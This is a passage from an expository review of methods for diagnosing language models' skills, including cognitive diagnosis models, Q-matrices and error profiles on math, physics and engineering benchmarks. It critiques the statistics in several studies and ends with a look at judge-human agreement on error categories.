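The final column shows each likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods, 1.04. The model probably knows the formula and can't handle the units, but there is a 9% chance that it has both skills and slipped on item 2.

### Profiles that more data cannot separate

"Units only" and "neither" have the same likelihood because both items require recall, and a model without recall can only guess. The profile is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data from the same two kinds of item would not determine whether a model that lacks recall can handle units.

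An item that requires only the units skill can help show whether the model has it. For example, the item could ask the model to convert 134 µmol/L to mg/dL and supply the conversion factor. If the model gets this item wrong too, the probability of "recall without units" rises from 82% to 93%. If the model gets it right, "units only" becomes 18 times as likely as "neither", and the most likely profile is "recall and units", at 48%, because the failure on item 2 now looks more like a slip.

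Yuqi Gu and Gongjun Xu list two requirements for DINA in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017). The Q-matrix must be complete, meaning that each skill has at least one item that requires only that skill. Each skill must also appear in at least three items.

Researchers don't know the slip and guess rates in advance, so they estimate them from the same answers they use to infer skills. For items that require only one skill, this takes at least three items. The unknowns are the share of test-takers who have the skill, plus a slip rate and a guess rate for each item. With two items there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies, because the frequencies of the four possible answer patterns must add up to 100%. With three items there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

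A follow-up, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), covers the case where researchers must also learn the Q-matrix from the answers. Completeness is still necessary because, without it, some profiles are equivalent and researchers can't determine how common each one is, however much data they have.

### When one skill makes up for another

DINA treats skills as all or nothing, and strength in one cannot compensate for a lack of another. Multidimensional item response theory drops both assumptions. In its usual form, each skill is a quantity on a continuous scale, and the skills add up:

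P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels of recall and unit handling, a₁ and a₂ are how much the item draws on each, and b is its difficulty. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 and b is 2, a model with both levels at 1.5 has a 73% chance of success, and so does a model with levels of 4 and −1.

Whether one skill can compensate for another depends on the methods available for solving the item, which a single row of zeros and ones in the Q-matrix can't represent. On item 2, perfect recall of the mg/dL formula does not help a model that never converts units. A model that remembers the µmol/L version, with its constant of 1.04, has no need to convert. In that case recall does make up for weak unit handling, and the Q-matrix is wrong to require both skills.

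On some items a model needs all the listed skills to do well, while on others one is enough. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A puzzle about people trading books requires keeping track of both events and objects. Among models that had both skills by the paper's estimates, 74% solved it, compared with 33% and 22% of those with only one and 10% of those with neither. The other item combined a word limit with a dialogue in Urdu, and 97% of models with only the word-count skill succeeded, slightly more than the 93% with both. *SKILLEVAL* therefore uses a small neural network to combine the skills. The network ignores skills that the Q-matrix does not list for an item, and a higher level of a skill can never lower the predicted chance of success.

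Continuous skills have their own identifiability problem. In the formula above, one could replace recall and units with their sum and difference, and adjust a₁ and a₂ so that every prediction stays the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers alone which pair is real. The Q-matrix removes this ambiguity by fixing some weights at zero. For item 1, the weight on units must be zero, which rules out a scale that mixes the two skills.

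Fixing the scales with a Q-matrix makes skill estimates much more consistent between training runs. Arda and colleagues trained their method five times from different random starting points, and each skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For IRTNet, a method with hundreds of unnamed dimensions and no Q-matrix, the correlations were about zero. Rotating one run's results to match another's raised these correlations only to between 0.10 and 0.43. A stable estimate can still be labeled with the wrong skill, because a Q-matrix full of mistakes would also fix the scales.

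### Do skill profiles predict unseen answers?

A profile that captures real differences between models should predict answers that were not used to fit it. Its separate skill scores add little unless they predict those answers better than ordinary item response theory, which gives each model a single ability and each item a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply success depends on ability).

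Three projects besides SkillEval have applied these methods to language models. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) fits DINA to answers on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a neural version of multidimensional item response theory, much like SkillEval's, to three sets of mathematics questions. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents FinCDM, a framework for finance. Its main test has three expert-written questions for each of 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam.

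The table gives predictive accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Study | Models | Items | Skills | AUC with skills | AUC with a single ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | 0.82 for new answers to known items; 0.72 for new items | 0.86 for known items; cannot predict new ones |
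| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | No test on unseen answers in the main analysis | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | 2,599 | 35 | 0.80 to 0.89 for new items | 0.50 |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210, plus 101 from an older test | 70 | 0.99, but for the answers used to fit the method | None |

None of these results shows a clear gain from using skills. The largest apparent gain, in *Beyond Scores*, follows from the design of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave every new item the same default difficulty and discrimination. A method with a single ability then predicts the same probability for all of a model's answers, so its AUC for that model must be 0.50. The skill-based method's predictions could still vary between items with different rows in the Q-matrix. If every model did poorly on calculus, for example, a calculus label would improve the predictions even if all the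 models had identical profiles. A fairer baseline would combine a single ability with the average difficulty of items with the same labels.

On known items, SkillEval did worse than the method with a single ability, by about four points. This comparison favors the single-ability method, which learned each item's difficulty from thousands of answers, while SkillEval had to estimate it from the item's text. In another, more informative experiment, Arda and colleagues took 200 models that the method had not seen and predicted which new items each would solve. Almost all the predictive power came from knowing which items are hard. The AUC was 0.68 when every model had the same average profile, and 0.69 when each had a profile based on all its answers to 7,618 other items.

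The profiles were more useful for choosing a model. For each of 1,905 new items, SkillEval picked the model it judged most likely to solve it, and the chosen model was right 65.7% of the time. Always using the model with the best overall record gave 61.6%, and always using the one with the highest single ability gave 61.1%. The model with the highest single ability did much better than the one with the best overall record on MATH (53% against 38%) but worse on a test of following instructions (68% against 81%). Using whichever of the two was better on each of the five benchmarks would have given about 64%. Much of SkillEval's advantage could therefore come from knowing that different models suit different benchmarks, without any finer knowledge of skills.

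FinCDM's 0.99 is not evidence of predictive power, because Kuang and colleagues' method breaks the table of answers into a few smaller tables and multiplies them together to reconstruct it. With enough latent skills, such a method can reproduce any table, including its noise. The team's check of the diagnoses is similarly limited. FinCDM's diagnosis was that Claude 3.5 had not mastered two of the concepts, and the model had answered all six questions on them incorrectly, but counting right answers for each concept would have led to the same diagnosis.

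### When a language model writes the Q-matrix

A wrong entry in the Q-matrix causes errors to be attributed to the wrong skill. In the two-item example, the probability that the model has the recall skill is 91%, the total for the two profiles that include it. If the Q-matrix omits units for item 2, the wrong answer counts as evidence against recall, and the probability falls to 65%. If the same omission affects many items, a model that is bad only at units will appear to be bad at recalling formulas.

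Errors in matching skills to items are common. Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the skills for each item, then grouped the resulting 13,276 different phrases by meaning into 100 skills. When three engineers checked a sample of 780 pairs of items and skills, at least two accepted 83.6% of them. The check could catch skills an item didn't need, but not needed skills that were missing. One item grouped under "Quadratic Formula" asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a and b lie in given ranges, which doesn't require the formula.

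Other checks give similar or lower figures. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose concepts from a fixed school curriculum and labelled 79.3% of 400 questions correctly. Tamboli and colleagues cite a small study of a reading test in which the best language model agreed more closely with an expert-validated Q-matrix than four human raters did, but the other models did worse than the raters.

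The labels also depend on whether the labelling model is given a worked solution. Arda and colleagues compared labels produced with and without one for 2,470 mathematics and science items. The two sets had an overlap of 0.37, where 1 would mean identical wording, compared with 0.73 for two runs that both used the question alone. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because different wording can describe the same skill. Still, labels based on a worked solution reflect one method, and another method may need different skills. A judge model rated neither set better overall.

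Liu and colleagues try to correct the Q-matrix using the answers themselves. They first group items with similar question and solution text, which gives each item a single skill. They treat each entry as 90% likely to be right, and the procedure changes an entry when the pattern of answers provides strong enough evidence against it. One item, about finding the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9, started with the label "Range of Functions". The procedure added "Solve Equations", which the solution does require.

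Other changes are less convincing. One item asks for a + b when two quadratic equations share a root. The procedure replaced its label for complex numbers with "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions", although the question has nothing obvious to do with the range of a function. The procedure chooses labels that fit the pattern of right and wrong answers, and a label can fit because the same models happen to solve both groups of items, in which case the skill's name no longer describes what the items have in common.

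Even an accurate list of the skills people need to solve an item may not apply to a language model. Cui, Do and Sachan found that eight models often answered a question correctly while failing questions on its prerequisites. Given the 79.3% figure, some of these cases must be labelling errors. But a model that has memorised an answer, or uses a method no pupil would use, does not need the skills in the Q-matrix.

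### Few test-takers, and many of them related

Educational tests can have tens of thousands of test-takers. Zhang and colleagues used 41 models, 20 of them from the Qwen family, often as a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each item's difficulty is estimated from 41 answers, which contain less information than answers from 41 unrelated models would. In chemistry, the researchers estimated 58 abilities, more than the number of models.

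Kuang and colleagues used 30 models and three questions for each concept. They sometimes credited a less accurate model with more concepts. A GLM-4 model with 63% accuracy was credited with 40 of the 70 concepts, while a version of ByteDance's Doubao with 84% accuracy was credited with only 34. Doubao's errors may have been scattered over many concepts while GLM-4's were concentrated in a few, but noise could also explain the difference because there was so little data for each concept. The team also limited answers to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left little room for written working, so low scores on concepts that involve calculation may partly reflect that limit.

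With 28 skills, DINA allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible profiles, far more than the 2,765 models Liu and colleagues had. They cite a theorem that their kind of estimate becomes accurate as the data grow, but one of its conditions is that every possible profile occurs among the test-takers, which is impossible with so few models.

Their simulations are better evidence. In the hardest setting, with 30 skills, 1,000 items, and slip and guess rates of 0.3, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly. But even with 3,000 test-takers, it got the whole profile right for only 61% of them. The real data are probably harder still, because they contain more slips and, unlike the simulated answers, may not follow the DINA formula exactly.

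The choice of models can distort comparisons too. Liu and colleagues removed models that solved fewer than 5% of the items. In the remaining data, models based on Llama 2 averaged 28.5% accuracy, while those based on the newer Llama 3 averaged only 12.1%, probably because the filter removed most of the Llama 2 models and kept a few unusually strong ones.

Profiling a new model's skills also takes more answers than estimating its overall score. Arda and colleagues developed a procedure that chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. After 20 questions, it predicted benchmark scores with an average error of 6 percentage points, as accurate as using 100 random questions. But its estimates of individual skills at that point correlated at only 0.42 with those from the full set of answers, rising to 0.66 after 500 questions.

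### Skills that are really topics

The skills in these studies are mostly topics. Liu and colleagues' list includes "Circles and Angles", "Vector Operations" and "Word Problem with Percentage". A model that is weak on circles may fail to recall a theorem, choose the wrong one or make algebra mistakes, and the profile doesn't show which. The profile could help someone choose training problems, but not decide whether to give the model a formula sheet or a calculator.

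The slip rates suggest that these topics are not single abilities either. In Liu and colleagues' results, the guess rate averages 0.15 and the slip rate about one half. (They report 0.53, which is the slip rate according to their text but the chance of success according to their formula.) So a model that has "mastered" everything an item requires still fails about half the time. Slip rates were higher on items that fewer models solved (the correlation with accuracy was −0.88). The slip rate seems to measure how hard each item is within its topic, which a list of required topics can't describe.

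High slip rates also make each answer less informative. With a slip rate of 0.5 and a guess rate of 0.15, the probability of "recall without units" after the two answers in the creatinine example would be 46% instead of 82%. Hundreds of items can make up for this, but only if the list of skills is correct.

The setup of SkillEval favoured topic-specific skills. SkillEval instructed GPT-4o-mini not to use general labels such as "logical reasoning" and to split any skill that 100 or more items in a 10,000-item test would share. Under these rules, unit conversion would have become many separate skills, one for each subject.

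Arda and colleagues also tested whether their skill estimates add anything to simpler scores. They correlated each estimate with the models' accuracy on new items for that skill. The average correlation was 0.35 after controlling for overall accuracy, 0.135 after controlling for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and 0.021 after controlling for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks. For these models, the 100 skill estimates therefore add almost no information to the 38 subtask scores.

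Thirteen of Zhang and colleagues' 35 mathematical abilities are cognitive operations, such as retrieving knowledge, constructing a procedure and carrying one out. But their Q-matrix doesn't list constructing or carrying out a procedure for any of the 2,599 items, although nearly every mathematics problem requires a procedure. It lists knowledge retrieval for one of the 500 competition problems, and "synthesis and evaluation" for 62% of all items. The problem seems to be the labelling rather than the list, because the language model had all 35 abilities to choose from. Their lists for physics and chemistry include unit conversion, so the method could in principle measure unit handling in those subjects.

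Topics are also easier to measure than operations for a mathematical reason. A benchmark has many items on geometry alone, but hardly any that require only recall or only unit handling. If almost every item requires recall, derivation and arithmetic together, the Q-matrix is not complete, and DINA cannot separate the three skills no matter how many models are tested.

Items with one demand removed could fill this gap. If a model has a calculator, so that arithmetic no longer matters, a creatinine item in mg/dL without the formula requires only recall. An item in µmol/L that supplies the mg/dL formula and the conversion factor requires only unit conversion, and one that supplies neither requires both. Three items of each kind would meet both of Gu and Xu's requirements, but they would have to use many formulas. Otherwise, the "recall" score would measure only whether a model remembers the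 Cockcroft-Gault formula.

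## Where models fail in mathematics, physics and engineering

Published profiles disagree about where models fail. In competition mathematics rewritten as stories, about 80% of failures come from formulation, the translation of words into mathematics. In Olympiad physics, most come from misunderstanding the situation or misapplying a law. In undergraduate engineering, most are calculation errors. The profiles disagree partly because they test different models, but more because they use different questions and error categories.

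### Turning a story into mathematics

In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite AIME and MATH problems as stories, which three experts then checked. One version keeps every condition explicit. The other, which exists only for AIME, turns some conditions into small puzzles. For example, a story might state that the indicator lights form exactly 300 different pairs instead of saying that there are 25 lights.

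| Model | AIME 2024 | As stories | With puzzles | AIME 2025 | As stories | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Each year has 30 problems and each of these models made one attempt, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

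The team then had GPT-5 classify the failures of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025. GPT-5 attributed about 80% of these failures to formulation. The team counted only failures on problems that the same model had solved in their original form, which excludes most of the problems whose mathematics was too hard for it. The 80% therefore applies only to the extra failures that the stories cause, and formulation would account for a smaller share of all failures.

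Flaws in the stories may also have caused some of these failures. In one story, the time a gear takes to rotate once "must not exceed six rotations per minute". DeepSeek-R1 failed to see that each rotation must take at least 10 seconds, but the sentence compares a time with a rate and could confuse a person too. Another story is based on a problem about whole numbers up to and including 729, but its numbers must be "below" a threshold that the reader can work out to be 729. Taken literally, this excludes 729 and changes the answer, so a model that read the story correctly would be marked wrong.

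Cao and colleagues also tested how much a correct formulation matters. In a separate run, they asked each model to write down only the mathematical core of each story, and a judge model compared this with the original problem. They then calculated two rates:

necessity = P(the formulation is right, given that the answer is right)

sufficiency = P(the answer is right, given that the formulation is right)

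GPT-5 scored 85.6% for necessity and 82.7% for sufficiency. The team concluded that success depends greatly on a correct formulation and that reasoning is a second bottleneck.

The necessity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of all the stories correctly, so necessity would have been about 81% even if its formulations were unrelated to its answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two rates are nearly equal on the 2024 problems (77.2% and 77.1%) but differ considerably on the 2025 problems (81.4% and 65.8%).

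The published rates also imply that GPT-5 correctly answered about 60% of the problems whose formulations the judge model marked wrong. It is very unlikely to have reached so many correct answers from wrong equations. GPT-5 wrote the formulations in a separate run, so it may have understood many of these problems correctly when it solved them. The judge model probably also rejected some correct formulations, since it agreed with human raters only a little over 90% of the time.

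Part of the weakness seems to come from unfamiliarity with the story format. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3-14B on ordinary problems raised its accuracy on the 2024 stories from 11.0% to 39.0%. Training it for the same number of steps on a mixture of ordinary problems and stories raised accuracy to 52.5%.

### Understanding the situation and choosing the formula

*PhysElite* draws its 11,586 problems from the training materials of prize-winning physics students. It separates slips from fundamental errors, and also sorts 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, into six categories. Errors in physical perception account for 31%, misapplied laws for 25%, algebra errors for 18%, incomplete derivations for 13%, misread geometry or diagrams for 8% and numerical errors for 6%. Numerical errors are rare partly because only one problem in eight has a numerical answer, while two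 thirds have a symbolic expression as the answer.

In one experiment, models received the usual schematic and a second diagram illustrating the physical process. The second diagram should help Claude if it often misunderstands what is happening physically, but its accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 28.4%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 24.0% to 26.7%. Either "physical perception" covers misunderstandings that a picture does not correct, or Claude made little use of the picture.

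Formula choice is easier to study in engineering, because many formulas hold only under certain conditions. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) uses 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow, the physics behind the heat shields of very fast vehicles. A judge model scored each solution 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight dimensions.

| Dimension | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
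|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.11 |
| Use of the given values | 1.91 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| Unit consistency | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.37 |
| Calculation | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.22 |
| Physical plausibility | 1.79 | 1.73 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Stating assumptions | 1.63 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| Interpreting the result | 1.77 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| Presentation | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

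Zheng and colleagues call formula selection the dominant failure because it was the judge's most frequent error tag, at about 18% of all tags. The dimension scores support this for Gemini 3 Flash, but the other three models in the table did slightly worse on calculation than on formula selection. The scores may also be too high. The judge's output was often cut off, so only 240 of GPT-5.2's solutions have marks for all eight dimensions, and these seem to be the better ones. The published dimension scores would give GPT-5.2 an overall score of about 92 out of 100, but its actual overall score was 88.

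The team also gave two models a calculator or a sheet of 20 common formulas. GPT-5.2's share of answers within 1% of the correct value rose from 52.4% to 57.1% with the calculator and to 54.8% with the formula sheet. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 33.3% to 38.1% with the calculator and to 40.5% with the sheet. All six percentages would fit a test of 42 items. If that was the size, the gains were only one to three answers, too few to show which aid matters more.

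Formula choice is a more obvious problem in specialist topics. GPT-5.2 averaged 93 out of 100 on Newtonian theory, which many textbooks cover, but 12 on viscous interaction, which few cover. The model can also choose the wrong formula for a well-known result. One item requires a proof that certain aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 reached the required conclusion using a theory for moderate supersonic speeds, which breaks down at very high speeds, and the judge gave the proof 20 out of 100.

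On standard undergraduate material, strong models no longer seem to need to be given the formulas. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents 150 templates, which are small programs that each generate an engineering problem with new numbers and a worked solution. The team has since tested 2026 models. Supplying the governing equations raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b from 81.0% to 87.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 98.0% to 98.9% and GPT-5.4 mini from 85.3% to 83.7%, but neither change is distinguishable from chance. By contrast, a similar aid added about 30 points in medical calculation, where the formulas are more obscure and the model was weaker. Some of the engineering questions already state the formula, so they don't test whether a model can recall it.

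### How common unit errors are

Estimates of how often models make unit errors range from almost never to about one answer in seven, even for strong models. The higher estimate comes from TPS-CalcBench, which checks the unit of each final answer separately from the number.

| Model | Failed the unit check | Gave no usable answer | Number missing or off by 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.4% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
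| GLM-5 | 13.8% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 0% | 19.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.6% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4% | 0% | 52.1% |

A model can fail the unit check without having missed a conversion. The program compares the unit as written with the expected one, so a missing label or unusual notation can fail, and GPT-5.2's failures may include its missing answers. A missed conversion, such as using kilopascals as pascals, usually puts the result off by far more than 50%. GLM-5 had errors of more than 50% on only 9.8% of items, from all causes. Missed conversions therefore probably spoiled fewer than one in ten of its answers, and some of the answers that failed the unit check must have had roughly correct numbers.

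The lower estimate comes from EngTrace. Three experts each read 137 wrong answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and labelled each answer with a category. Only one of the 411 labels was "unit". This estimate is probably too low. The automatic check accepts answers that differ from the correct value by certain unit factors, such as the 1,000 between metres and millimetres. This is fair to a model that answers in millimetres, but it can also pass a model that misses a conversion by the same factor, and the experts would never see that solution. Some questions also supply a formula with the conversion built in. For example, one gives Q = CiA/360 for peak water flow, with rainfall in mm per hour and area in hectares.

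A unit error can also look like bad arithmetic. In one published solution, Qwen3-235B-2507 had to calculate the viscosity of a gas from a formula in the question. The formula takes the molar mass in g/mol and the molecular diameter in ångströms, the units given in the question, but the numbers in the trace show that the model converted both to SI units. Its final division should have given 6.8 × 10¹³ Pa·s, an absurd viscosity for a gas, but it wrote 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. The correct answer is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The benchmark's arithmetic check flagged the division, although the first mistake was the unnecessary conversion. The model may have changed the exponent to make the result look plausible.

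Unit errors are more common in weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B in the medical study by Wang and colleagues.

### Errors in long derivations

In *PhysElite*, judge models divide each solution into its key steps and give each step full, half or no credit. Claude Opus 4.6 first lost credit at step 2.48 on average. Weaker open models first lost credit near step 1.4. The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed at the first step in 96.8% of cases.

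Claude's first error may come later because it is more reliable at every step, so the delay does not show a particular weakness at later steps. If every step in a long solution had a 40% chance of error, the first error would come at step 2.5 on average. With a 70% chance, it would come at about step 1.4. Failures confined to the last step were rare for every model, with a maximum of 7.8% for Claude.

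Length has a clearer effect in EngTrace, because the templates fix the intermediate quantities in the reference solution. gpt-oss-20b got no credit for 6.1% of its answers on problems with one such quantity and 25.4% on problems with six or more. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 0% and 1.1%. Across all eleven models, each additional quantity raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

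*PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an older physics benchmark, shows an even steeper decline. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,200 problems. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 75% on knowledge questions, which take an average of 3.3 steps, but only 32% on the hardest problems, which take an average of 15.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' inability to stay accurate over consecutive steps.

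The step scores suggest that one early mistake often causes most of the lost marks. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% on answers and earned 51.5% of the marks for individual steps. If each step independently had about that chance of success, the model would complete even five in a row only 4% of the time, too rarely to explain its answer score. Good and bad steps must therefore cluster within solutions. This is partly a result of the marking, which compares each step's value with the reference, so a single wrong value can make all the later ones wrong.

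In *PhysElite*, four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored at least 10 points higher on hard problems than on medium ones, while human contestants did steadily worse as difficulty rose. *PhysElite* attributes the models' higher scores on hard problems to developers training them on competition problems, which resemble the hard problems more than the medium ones.

Models of that earlier generation were also poor at repairing their derivations. When Zhang and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 its previous solution and asked it to try again, its score on a 200-problem subset fell from 56.6% to 52.3%. When they also pointed out and explained the first error, its score rose to only 58.3%.

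### Right answers with flawed steps

The largest gap between answers and reasoning comes from a study of small models, but its figures cannot all be right. *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to about 4 billion parameters on 1,306 high-school physics questions, many of them multiple choice. Qwen 3 1.7B answered 84.7% correctly, but a judge model rated its reasoning fully correct on only 38.3%. Scaria and colleagues conclude that small models rely too much on recognising patterns.

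The paper also reports a weighted score, which gives full credit for fully correct reasoning and half credit for partly correct reasoning. If only 38.3% of the solutions were fully correct, this score could be at most 69.1%. The paper reports 85.0%, which would require at least 70% of the solutions to be fully correct. Several other models in the study also have pairs of scores that cannot both be right. One possible explanation is that the researchers divided the number of fully correct solutions by twice the number of questions, which is the right divisor only for the weighted score. In that case, the true figure for Qwen would be about 77%, and the gap between its scores for answers and reasoning would be small.

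Stronger models on harder problems provide better evidence of flawed steps. In *PhysElite*, Grok-4.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 33.7% of the problems correctly, but it "fully completes" only 21.8% of them. If that means full credit for every step, more than a third of its correct answers contained a faulty step. Some of these steps may only have been incomplete, since they could have earned half credit. Yeadon and colleagues, who counted only genuine errors, found them in about one in six correct answers.

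Gull and colleagues report that strong models differ more in their derivations than in their final answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have nearly the same accuracy, at 98.8% and 98.7%, but Claude's solutions include 92.2% of the intermediate quantities in the reference solutions and DeepSeek's include 89.9%. Some of the missing quantities are ones the model's own method doesn't need. Without those cases, the figures are 98.4% for Claude and 98.2% for DeepSeek, so the two models differ mainly in how closely they follow the reference method.

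The difference in arithmetic is larger. A program rechecked the calculations in each solution and flagged at least one error in 14.3% of Claude's correct answers, compared with 0.6% of DeepSeek's. An expert confirmed about 90% of the flags across the models. Claude shows more calculations per solution (5.3 against 3.3), but far too few more to explain the gap. The program read only the final response, not any separate reasoning before it, so Claude may have made some of these errors while writing up a solution it had already worked out correctly.

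Automatic checks miss many flawed steps, especially when the numbers are right. Gull and colleagues altered the stated rule in 60 correct solutions without changing any digits. In one, they changed the rule for a channel's hydraulic radius to perimeter divided by area, while the calculation below it still correctly divided area by perimeter. The numerical checks caught none of the 60 errors, and the best of four judge models caught 22.

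### Why the profiles point to different weaknesses

Different profiles can put the same mistake in different categories. In an example from *PhysReason*, a line of children 6 m long crosses a road 6 m wide at 0.5 m/s. A model calculated 6 / 0.5 = 12 seconds, but the crossing takes 24 seconds because the last child also has to walk the length of the line. Zhang and colleagues call this an error in analysing physical conditions. Cao and colleagues would probably call it a formulation error. It would probably count as a set-up error in EngTrace and, because the solution leaves out a given value, a parameter error in TPS-CalcBench. It also fits the dimension of extraction.

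The experts who read the EngTrace solutions assigned each one to the most fundamental error category that applied. Calculation was the least fundamental category, so a solution with both a wrong formula and an arithmetic slip counted as a formula error. Calculation still accounted for 64% of the readings, which is strong evidence that most of these wrong answers contained no more fundamental error.

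Differences between the questions explain much of the remaining disagreement. Many engineering templates supply every value and sometimes the formula, which leaves little to get wrong except the calculation. The Olympiad problems require a model to work out what is happening, and Cao and colleagues deliberately hid conditions in their stories. Set-up also becomes a larger obstacle as problems get harder. In EngTrace, calculation accounted for 88% of the readings on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones, while wrong formulas or principles rose from 3% to 28%. GPT-5 formulated 90.5% of the MATH stories correctly, but 73.3% of those from AIME 2025.

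Models can do well on a branch of physics in one benchmark and poorly on it in another. In *PhysElite*, models made the fewest first-step errors on thermodynamics and the most on optics. In *EngTrace*, thermodynamics was the weakest of 15 subjects for four of the eleven models. This is probably because the two benchmarks include different kinds of thermodynamics, since the *EngTrace* problems belong to chemical engineering.

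### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Calculation has improved most clearly, largely because newer models can reason at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on EngTrace rose from 85.2% to 96.9%. The full GPT-5.4, tested on a fifth of the problems, rose from 95.1% to 99.7%, and the share of its correct answers that contained a flagged calculation fell from 11.7% to 2.7%. Some of the remaining errors are hardly failures of reasoning. Of the 126 answers from the five best models that the benchmark marked fully wrong, 38 were within 0.2% of the correct value but did not have the number of digits the question required.

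Unit handling has also improved in at least one family of models. GLM-4.7 failed the unit check in TPS-CalcBench on 23.6% of items, and its successor, GLM-5, failed it on 13.8%. Both models answered every item.

Progress in formulation is harder to judge. GPT-5 solved more of the AIME stories than o3 did, but it also solved more of the original problems. When conditions were hidden in puzzles, GPT-5's score fell 10 points on the 2024 problems and 23 on the 2025 ones, while o3's fell about 17 in both years. Each year has only 30 problems, too few to show whether the newer model is less sensitive to the wording.

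Models had the most room to improve in Olympiad physics. In *PhysElite*, GPT-4o answered 10.4% of the problems correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 24.0%, compared with 48.5% for prize-winning students. GPT-5.2's derivations were also better, earning 42.6% of the credit for steps, compared with 25.0% for GPT-4o's.

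## Whether raters put a failure in the same category

Most error profiles depend on a rater, often a judge model, to assign each wrong solution to a category. If another careful rater would sort the same solutions differently, a finding such as "most errors are calculation errors" partly reflects the choice of rater.

Beesetty (2026) tested this in detail in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, which began as a profiling study comparing how often models make a mistake he calls compositional collapse. The model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops it or misuses it. In the creatinine item, for example, a model would write down the factor of 0.85 for women and then leave it out of the calculation. When he checked the labels, he found that they depended heavily on how he had produced them.

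### Correcting for chance agreement

Beesetty's judge model was Claude Sonnet 5. Native speakers of the test's languages reviewed a sample of the same solutions and found 142 with a wrong final answer. The judge and a human decided separately whether each of these was a collapse.

| | Human: collapse | Human: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
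| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 solutions, or 50.7%. But two raters who assigned labels at random would also agree on some. The judge chose "collapse" 66.2% of the time and the humans 36.6% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree this often:

chance agreement = 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.457

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

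kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.093

The kappa of 0.093, calculated from unrounded values, means that agreement between the judge and the humans was only 9% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

The same raters did agree on whether the final answer was right, giving the same verdict on 97.8% of 178 solutions (kappa 0.932). All four disagreements involved solutions that had been cut short, either in the reviewer's copy or in the model's original output. So the humans could follow the solutions and the judge could grade them, but they applied the category differently.

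### When a failure fits two categories

The full study covered 11 languages and 12 models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received 22 school-level word problems in nine of the languages. The 22 problems had only eight structures, with the numbers changed. The models produced 2,316 usable solutions, of which 1,546 were wrong.

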